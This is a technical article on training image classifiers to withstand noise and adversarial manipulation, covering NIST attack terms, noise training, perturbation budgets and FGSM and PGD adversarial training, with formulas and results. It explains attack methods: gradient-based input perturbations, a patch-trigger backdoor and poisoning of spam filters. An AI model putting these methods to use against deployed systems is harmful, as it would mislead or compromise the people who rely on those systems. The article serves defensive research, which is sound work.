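# Training Models to Withstand Noisy and Malicious Data: Input Perturbations, Weight Perturbations and Their Cost in Accuracy

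## Attacks, noise and the terms used to describe them

Robust training is a group of methods for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when its data are noisy or someone has tampered with them. In most of these methods, the developer deliberately alters the model's inputs, weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) during training, and adjusts the model until its predictions hold despite the alteration. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, although researchers have applied the same ideas to contaminated training sets and to language models. The protection usually has drawbacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that the best-known method tends to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary data and makes training more expensive.

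### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and the label might be "panda" or "stop sign". The label also depends on the classifier's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network typically computes a score for every label, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label.

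The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong a prediction is, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. In ordinary training, the developer looks for weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that this procedure uses the training data as they are. It does not account for inputs that differ slightly from those in the dataset.

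The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. The gradient for the weights gives the direction in which a small step lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. The same calculation works for the input if the weights are held fixed. For an image, the gradient then shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

### How an adversarial example arises

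An attacker who knows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Each shift may be too small to see, but their effects on the loss add up.

A linear score shows why an attack can do more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, as many as there are in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If every pixel value moves up or down at random by 0.03, the score typically changes by about 0.017, because most of the shifts cancel. If an attacker instead chooses each direction according to the sign of the weight, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.92. This effect is about 55 times larger, though each pixel value changes by the same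 amount. A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it is often close enough to linear for the same method to work.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. Anderson and colleagues formally define one as an input $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$ and receives a different label from the model. Their first illustration is the well-known panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after imperceptible noise is added. The change can also be visible. They show a stop sign with stickers on it, which any driver can still read but deep-learning models can get wrong.

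According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2004 that spam filters based on linear classifiers have adversarial examples, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to produce them with gradients. There is less agreement on why neural networks are so vulnerable. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of the data lies close to the decision boundary, the surface at which the classifier switches from one label to another, so a small change can move an input across it. This describes the weakness but doesn't explain why training puts the boundary there. Anderson and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that networks memorise their training data and that they learn surface regularities of images instead of more abstract features.

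### Where trouble enters

NIST maintains the nearest thing to an official vocabulary for attacks. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft for comment, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), under the same title as the 2025 taxonomy. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agents, systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal, and NIST (2026) announced a new index of attacks on them. The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI". It builds on the series that includes the 2025 edition, and the definitions below come from that edition.

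*Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) distinguishes random input noise from adversarial perturbations by intent: noise arises by itself while people generate or collect data, whereas an attacker designs an adversarial perturbation, usually by searching for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) consider a wider class of "natural" perturbations, such as when two pictures of one object differ because the camera moved slightly, something hides part of the object, or the colours are more saturated. NIST's taxonomy has no term for noise or natural perturbations because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker.

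NIST uses the term evasion for deliberate changes to the inputs of a trained model, made at the time of use and without altering the model itself. These changes can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients. So it is not always clear from the form of a change whether it is noise or an attack. The distinction matters mainly because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

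Training against deliberate changes does not always protect a model against accidental ones. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) found that adversarial training, in which the developer trains on inputs altered to maximise the loss, improved accuracy on adversarial inputs but lowered it on both naturally perturbed and clean images. Training on elastic deformations, occlusions and wave-like distortions helped with both kinds of perturbation and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. In the later study, on six datasets, Gulshad and Smeulders report that training on natural perturbations gave better results than adversarial training even on adversarial images. That last result calls for some caution, because Vassilev and colleagues do not include training on natural variations among the three classes of defence against evasion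 that have stood up to stronger attacks.

Annotators can mislabel training data by mistake, and these errors are again outside NIST's scope. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or modifies training examples. Label flipping is a simple form in which the attacker supplies examples with incorrect labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, as when anyone may submit a file to a malware database and anti-virus software then labels it. Some poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. An early attack on spam filters used spam messages full of words common in legitimate mail, so the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail too. Other poisoning changes the prediction for only a few chosen inputs.

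A backdoor is a behaviour introduced by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Testing on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

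The remaining point of entry is the stored weights, which can change without an attacker when faulty memory flips a bit or compression rounds them to fewer digits. NIST calls tampering with them model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. It is most common in federated learning, where one of the many participants training a shared model may send in corrupted updates, and in supply chains, where a company downloads a model that someone else has already altered. A developer can train a model to tolerate small random errors in its weights, but no training helps once an attacker can replace the trained weights.

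### Threat model, budget and accuracy

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but researchers make it to test a model against the worst case. Keeping a model secret also protects it less than one might expect, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, and an attacker can also craft an adversarial example on a substitute model and use it against the target.

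How much an attacker may change is the budget, written $\varepsilon$, and a norm measures it. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, the two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. They can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small image by 0.031 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, while shifting a single value by 0.5 makes both norms 0.5. A budget is therefore meaningful only if its norm is stated. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This budget is about 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

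Norms are a proxy for whether two images look the same to a person, which is harder to define. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts but hardly changes how the picture looks. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat rotations and deformations as a separate, unrestricted kind of attack. A model that withstands every change within an ℓ∞ budget may still fail on a tilted image.

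Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Zhang and colleagues use an exact definition, in which an input counts as a failure if the model mislabels any point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Those points include the unaltered input, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the two are equal when $\varepsilon$ is zero. A correctly classified input that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary counts towards clean accuracy only.

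In experiments, researchers can usually check only the points their attack finds, and a weak attack misses many. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Zhang and colleagues trained kept 56.61% accuracy under one attack and 81.24% under another with the same budget. The lower figure is more informative, but it is still only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy within that budget.

### The common objective

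Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula, which most later work on robust training either uses or modifies:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The goal is to find the weights that minimise the worst loss within the allowed region, averaged over the data.

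The inner maximum, which the attacker tries to find, is the highest loss that any allowed change to one example can produce when the weights are fixed. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that make these highest losses low on average. Because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, the developer cannot prepare a set of altered images once and train on them, but has to search for bad perturbations again after each adjustment of the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

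If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training, which produces what researchers often call a vanilla model. Replacing the maximum with an average over random perturbations gives training on noise. This is a weaker requirement, since a model can do well on nearly all random perturbations and still fail on the one an attacker would choose. $\mathcal{S}$ can also contain perturbations of the weights instead of the input, in which case the goal is a low loss at every nearby setting of the weights.

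Mądry and colleagues stress that a low value of the objective guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds, because the loss is then small for every allowed perturbation. The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. For a large network, the inner maximum is also too hard to compute exactly, so developers use a search that may miss the worst case. Poisoned data raise a separate problem because the objective relies on the labels $y$ being correct. Minimising it on a training set with flipped labels may produce a model that keeps giving wrong answers when its inputs are perturbed.

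The term "structural perturbation" has no settled meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe their subject as defence against "structural perturbations around input data", by which they mean bounded changes to an input. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* lists "structural transformations" separately from random noise and adversarial perturbations. Below, a perturbation is any deliberate, bounded change to an input, an internal activation or the weights. A structural perturbation is a perturbation that the developer makes in a controlled way during training, either around an input or in the model's weights or activations.

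Each source of trouble calls for its own kind of training:

| Source of trouble | NIST's term | Training meant to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in inputs | None (no attacker) | Training on randomly altered inputs |
| Deliberate changes to inputs in use | Evasion | Training on worst-case inputs, or training for a provable guarantee |
| Wrong or poisoned training data | Data poisoning, including label flipping and backdoors; none for honest mistakes | Training that removes suspect examples or limits their influence |
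| Errors or tampering in stored weights | Model poisoning; none for accidental errors | Training with perturbed weights, for small errors only |

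## Choosing what the model must withstand

Before training, the developer must choose the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations. This means deciding whether the model should withstand typical random changes or the worst possible change, which norm measures the changes, and how large they may be. These choices depend on where the model will be used.

### Random noise as a penalty on sensitivity

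In noise training, the developer adds a fresh random vector to each input every time it comes up, so the network never has to fit exactly the same point twice. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed what this amounts to when the noise is small. Take a network with one output $y(x)$, a target value $t$ and a squared-error loss. Let the noise $\xi$ have independent entries with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. Expanding $y(x+\xi)$ as a Taylor series and averaging over the noise gives

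$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (y-t)^2 + \eta^2\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + \eta^2\,(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The terms linear in the noise vanish because positive and negative values cancel. The sum of squared slopes is large when small changes in the input move the output a lot. The last term depends on the curvature of the output and on the residual $y-t$, and it can be negative. Bishop argued that the developer can ignore it. At the minimum of the loss, the output almost equals the average target for that input, so the residuals nearly cancel and the term contributes only at order $\eta^4$. Training with small noise therefore has the same minimum as training on clean data with an added penalty on sensitivity. Statisticians call this kind of penalty, which favours smooth functions, Tikhonov regularisation. A similar result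 holds for cross-entropy.

The argument holds only if the noise is small, data is plentiful and the network is flexible. According to *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, An objected in 1996 that noise also introduces a term that depends on the fitting residuals. Bishop's formula includes such a term, so the disagreement seems to be about whether it averages out. It may not if the network can't fit the data closely or training stops early.

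### What noise training does for corrupted images

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, tested noise training on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, blur, fog and compression. They trained on clean images for five passes through the data, added noise to every image for one pass, and repeated the cycle. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with Gaussian noise lowered the average error on corrupted images from 52.6% to 47.5%. When the average left out the noise corruptions, the error still fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. Error on clean images also fell slightly, from 25.7% to 24.9%.

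The authors also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the much larger ImageNet collection. Training with Gaussian noise reduced its error on images with Gaussian noise from 80.2% to 75.2%. The error also fell on blurred images, though by less, from 68.0% to 65.2% for defocus blur and from 64.4% to 61.6% for motion blur. The model still misclassified most of the corrupted images.

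Training more heavily on noisy images can make a model less accurate on clean ones. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, Wiemann and colleagues limited the weight updates made on noisy images to 0.4 times the size of those made on clean ones. When they raised this factor to 2, the error on corrupted images fell further, to 43.5%, but the error on clean images rose to 26.9%, which is worse than with no noise at all. AugMix, which combines several transformations of each image, was more effective than noise on corrupted images. It reduced the error on them to 36.9% by itself, and adding Gaussian noise reduced it only a little more, to 35.3%.

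The gains are much larger when the developer knows which corruption to expect. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested each model on the same corruption. When a fifth of the pixels were turned black or white at random, a model trained on clean images was right only about 25% of the time. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 91% or higher. Applying strong blur to the same share of training images raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to over 80%. However, blurring a high proportion of the training images substantially reduced accuracy on clean images.

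Studies disagree on how far such gains carry over to other corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Gaussian blur helped with new blurred images and fine-tuning on Gaussian noise helped with new noisy ones, but neither helped with the other family of corruptions. Wiemann and colleagues found modest transfer, possibly because they alternated clean and noisy passes through a full training set, whereas the fine-tuning used only 10,000 images.

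The distribution of the noise matters as well. Gaussian noise rarely produces very large values, but faulty sensors and transmission errors often do. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* compares Gaussian noise with alpha-stable noise, a family that includes Gaussian noise at $\alpha = 2$ and produces extreme values more often as $\alpha$ decreases. Training with $\alpha$ near 1 gave much better accuracy than Gaussian training on data with sudden spikes, and about the same or better accuracy on clean data and data with Gaussian noise. However, the networks were small, and the one for handwritten digits had only three layers of three units each.

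### Why noise is not enough against an attacker

The linear score from the previous section shows how little noise training does about the worst case. It has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, so with a budget of 8/255 the worst-case shift is

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

With random signs, the standard deviation of the shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

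$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

Bishop's formula is exact for a linear score. If the original prediction was right, random changes of this size add $0.017^2$, or about 0.0003, to the average squared error. The attack adds $0.96^2$, or about 0.93, which is 3,072 times as much. The loss in noise training therefore barely reflects the weakness that an attacker exploits. To add as much error as the attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.74 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any image unrecognisable.

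Experiments on real networks support this. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise using stability training, which penalises differences between the outputs for a clean image and a noisy copy. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.64%, close to the 95.29% of a standard model with the same architecture. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in small steps that raise the loss and returns it to the allowed region after each step. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 0.15%. A network trained on worst-case inputs by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% accuracy under the same attack, but only 87.30% on clean images.

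Random noise is a reasonable choice for a model whose inputs may come from poor sensors but not from attackers, since it reduces clean accuracy only slightly and may even improve it. If anyone has a reason to fool the model, the developer needs worst-case training or a provable guarantee. Noise has a separate use in obtaining such a guarantee.

### Which norm

For a linear score with weights $w$, the largest shift an attacker can cause has a simple formula under each norm:

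$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_2, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty.$$

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the example, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a shift of 0.96, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows 0.28 and an ℓ1 budget of 4 allows 0.04. The norm also affects what the model learns. Training against ℓ∞ changes penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours relying on a few strong pixels. With ℓ1 changes, the penalty falls on the largest absolute weight, so training favours spreading the score over many pixels.

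An ℓ∞ budget suits a threat that alters the whole image faintly. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. For example, an ℓ1 budget of 4 permits turning four values from black to white, or changing all 3,072 by about 0.0013. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to any single value and reran three ℓ1 attacks. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model. A developer who picks ℓ1 because they expect large changes to a few pixels may therefore face faint, widespread changes instead.

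A separate limit on each input also ignores changes that many inputs share. Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, give the example of gene-expression data, where all samples from one laboratory batch may be off by the same amount. Standard adversarial training looks for the worst change to each sample separately. This is a stricter test than one shared change, and the model may lose accuracy by defending against changes that cannot occur. Farnia and colleagues instead restrict training perturbations to patterns shared across samples.

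### Where 8/255 comes from

The usual budget for small colour images is a convention. Zhang and colleagues use 0.031 (8/255, rounded down) for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and they derive neither number from a test of human vision. They report the results of Mądry and colleagues at the same budgets. Once several groups had used a budget, later groups had good reason to keep it, because robust accuracies at different budgets are not comparable.

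The two values differ by a factor of about ten because the images differ. Most pixels in a scanned digit are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of mid-grey and the digit stays legible. The same change would ruin many photographs. A budget that suits one dataset may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

The choice of perturbation budget also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, notes that a budget of 8/255 is common in white-box tests, while attacks prepared on other models typically need 16/255 or 32/255. In its own tests at 8/255, white-box attacks succeeded at least 96.1% of the time. Attacks made without access to the target detector succeeded 48.3% to 93.6% of the time at 8/255 and 61.5% to 98.6% at 32/255, depending on the detector. Training for the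 larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy, and a large enough change to an image can make its original label wrong.

### When the threat differs from the one in training

A model can do well within the perturbation budget used in training and fail just outside it. Suppose the linear score exceeds the decision threshold by 1.0. An attack at 8/255 lowers the score by 0.96 and fails, but one at 9/255 lowers it by 1.08 and succeeds. Real networks degrade more gradually across a whole test set, but their protection still fades as perturbations grow. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a case in which an adversarially trained model was only marginally better than an ordinary one once distortions reached 20/255.

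Changing the type of attack can be worse. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the accuracy of classifiers trained against one attack and tested against twelve. Some of the results, in percent, are:

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Spatial warp | Recolouring | All twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 90.04 | 83.95 | 7.57 | 5.27 | 33.91 | 0.51 |
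| ℓ∞ | 84.51 | 81.71 | 58.39 | 43.49 | 67.82 | 13.20 |
| Spatial warp | 83.31 | 77.58 | 1.45 | 69.81 | 13.43 | 1.04 |

The last column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under every attack. The ℓ2-trained model does very well against ℓ2 changes but is nearly useless against ℓ∞ changes. Training against ℓ∞ changes carried over much better to other attacks, but how well it carries over depends on the budgets as well as the norms. For an image with 3,072 values, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers every change within an ℓ2 budget of 8/255 and many larger ones, with ℓ2 norms of up to 1.74.

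Robust training can also make a model more vulnerable to other changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which covers 32 attacks of five types on ImageNet images, found that training against elastic deformations gave little protection against other attacks and sometimes made models less robust to them. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarial fine-tuning helped with structural variations in images but not with shifts in colour.

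A norm budget covers neither rotations nor patches. If a slight rotation moves the edge between a black area and a white one by one pixel, values along the edge change by 1.0, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. A patch changes only a small area of the image, but it can change that area without limit. In the linear example on a mid-grey image, an attacker who controls an 8-by-8 patch can move 192 values by 0.5 each, which shifts the score by 0.96. That is as much as the 8/255 attack on the whole image, with only 6% of the pixels. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that adversarial patches reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 76.08% to 29.78%, and that of the older VGG-16 from 78.30% to 46.45%. These figures don't isolate the effect of training for another threat.

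The developer can include such changes in $\mathcal{S}$ if they are foreseeable. Zhang and colleagues did this for a network that distinguishes birds from bicycles, using a version of their training method that accounts for spatial transformations. Under an attack that included random spatial transformations, the network was right on 95% of the images it answered when it could decline to answer on a fifth of them. The result is encouraging, but the task had only two classes and the attack searched for errors without using the network's gradients.

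## Training on worst-case inputs

In adversarial training, the developer searches $\mathcal{S}$ for harmful perturbations to each batch of examples before updating the weights. Versions of the method differ mainly in how thorough this search is.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every entry by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

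$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear within the budget, this would be the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbation. It is the same attack used on the linear score in earlier sections.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of up to the same size instead, the error on FGSM images was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training also reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

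However, they used the same one-step attack for training and testing. Mądry and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with PGD, a stronger, multi-step attack. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of PGD images. Its higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is suspicious. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label, which researchers call label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute this effect to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise.

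### Several steps: PGD training

PGD training replaces the single large step of FGSM with several small ones, as follows:

```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε            (random start)
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                       (step)
        δ ← clip δ to the range −ε to ε           (projection)
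        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                 (valid pixel values)
    θ ← θ − τ · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) for θ  (weight update)
```

Here $\alpha$ is the size of an attack step and $\tau$ is the learning rate. Clipping sets any entry outside the range to the nearest allowed value. The weights stay fixed during the attack, and the perturbation stays fixed during the weight update.

Common settings for CIFAR-10 are a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. Mądry and colleagues used the same budget and step size but seven steps. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, and the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end can still reach the other.

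PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss although a worse perturbation exists elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss is unlikely to do much better than PGD. These results don't rule out a much worse perturbation that all such searches miss. During training, one random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one each time it comes up.

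The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training would have produced a useful classifier.

### One update by hand

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can work through a complete update by hand. The score is $s = w \cdot x$, the model predicts label +1 when $s$ is positive, and the loss for an example with label +1 is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. Suppose the weights are $w = (2, -1)$, the input is $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ with label +1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2.

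1. **Clean score.** The score is $2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so the model is right. The loss is about 0.513.
2. **Attack.** The gradient of the loss for the input is $-\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,w \approx (-0.803,\ 0.401)$. Its signs are $(-1, +1)$, so the attack subtracts 0.2 from the first entry and adds 0.2 to the second. The new input is $x' = (0.1, 0.4)$.
3. **Worst-case score.** The score is now $2 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, which is wrong, and the loss rises to about 0.798.
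4. **Weight update.** The gradient for the weights at $x'$ is $-\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}}\,x' \approx (-0.055,\ -0.220)$. One step at learning rate 1 gives $w \approx (2.055,\ -0.780)$.
5. **Result.** The attack still moves the input to $(0.1, 0.4)$, where the score is now about $-0.107$.

The model still gets the attacked input wrong, but by about half as much. Two more updates make the worst-case score positive, at about 0.069. The attack needs only one step because the score is linear. PGD with enough small steps would end at the same point.

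An ordinary update on the clean input would have given weights of about $(2.120, -0.920)$ and a worst-case score of about $-0.156$. The sum of the absolute weights determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can move the score. The ordinary update raises this sum from 3 to 3.04, while the adversarial update lowers it to 2.835.

For logistic regression, the worst-case loss also has an exact formula. With label +1, it is

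$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(w\cdot x \,-\, \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

Training on worst-case inputs resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out a difference. Here the penalty is inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin, whereas a standard weight penalty continues to apply.

### Why the worst input gives the right gradient

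The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum. Let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the worst-case loss. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

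$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

When computing the gradient, the developer can ignore any slight shift in the worst perturbation caused by a small change in the weights, because at a maximum no small allowed shift raises the loss to first order. In the worked example, differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss does give the same gradient as step 4, since $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is $(0.1, 0.4)$.

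Neural networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Many have units whose derivative jumps at zero, although Mądry and colleagues expect training almost never to land exactly on such a point. A more important problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum of the loss. The update then lowers the loss around that perturbation, but the loss at a worse perturbation may stay the same or rise.

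Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but it may not when there are ties. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ attains it. A developer who picks $\delta = 1$ gets a gradient of 1 and lowers $\theta$, which increases $|\theta|$. Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but near-ties may be common, since PGD found many different perturbations with almost equal losses. The case for using the method is therefore mostly empirical. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training, and the trained networks also withstood attacks other than PGD.

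### What the search costs

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so a weight update with ten attack steps takes roughly eleven of each. The attack steps must also run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last.

Measured slowdowns can be smaller than this count suggests. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a ratio of about seven rather than eight. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports 32.3 seconds per pass through the data with ten attack steps and roughly 5.4 seconds with none, for a small network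 trained on handwritten digits. That ratio is about six rather than eleven. One likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient only for the input, not the weights.

Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training to remove most of this extra computation. A single backward pass can provide the gradients for both the weights and the input, so their method updates both on each pass. To give each image several attack steps, it repeats each batch $m$ times in a row and makes $m$ times fewer passes through the dataset. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training. The model classified 85.96% of clean images correctly and 46.33% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for seven-step PGD training. With $m = 2$, clean accuracy rose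 to 91.45%, but accuracy under attack fell to 33.41%.

"Fast" adversarial training returns to FGSM but adds a random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, draw each entry of the perturbation at random from the allowed range, take one step of 10/255 and clip the result to the 8/255 budget. This needs two forward and backward passes per update. On CIFAR-10, the random start made the difference between failure and success:

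| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 50-step PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

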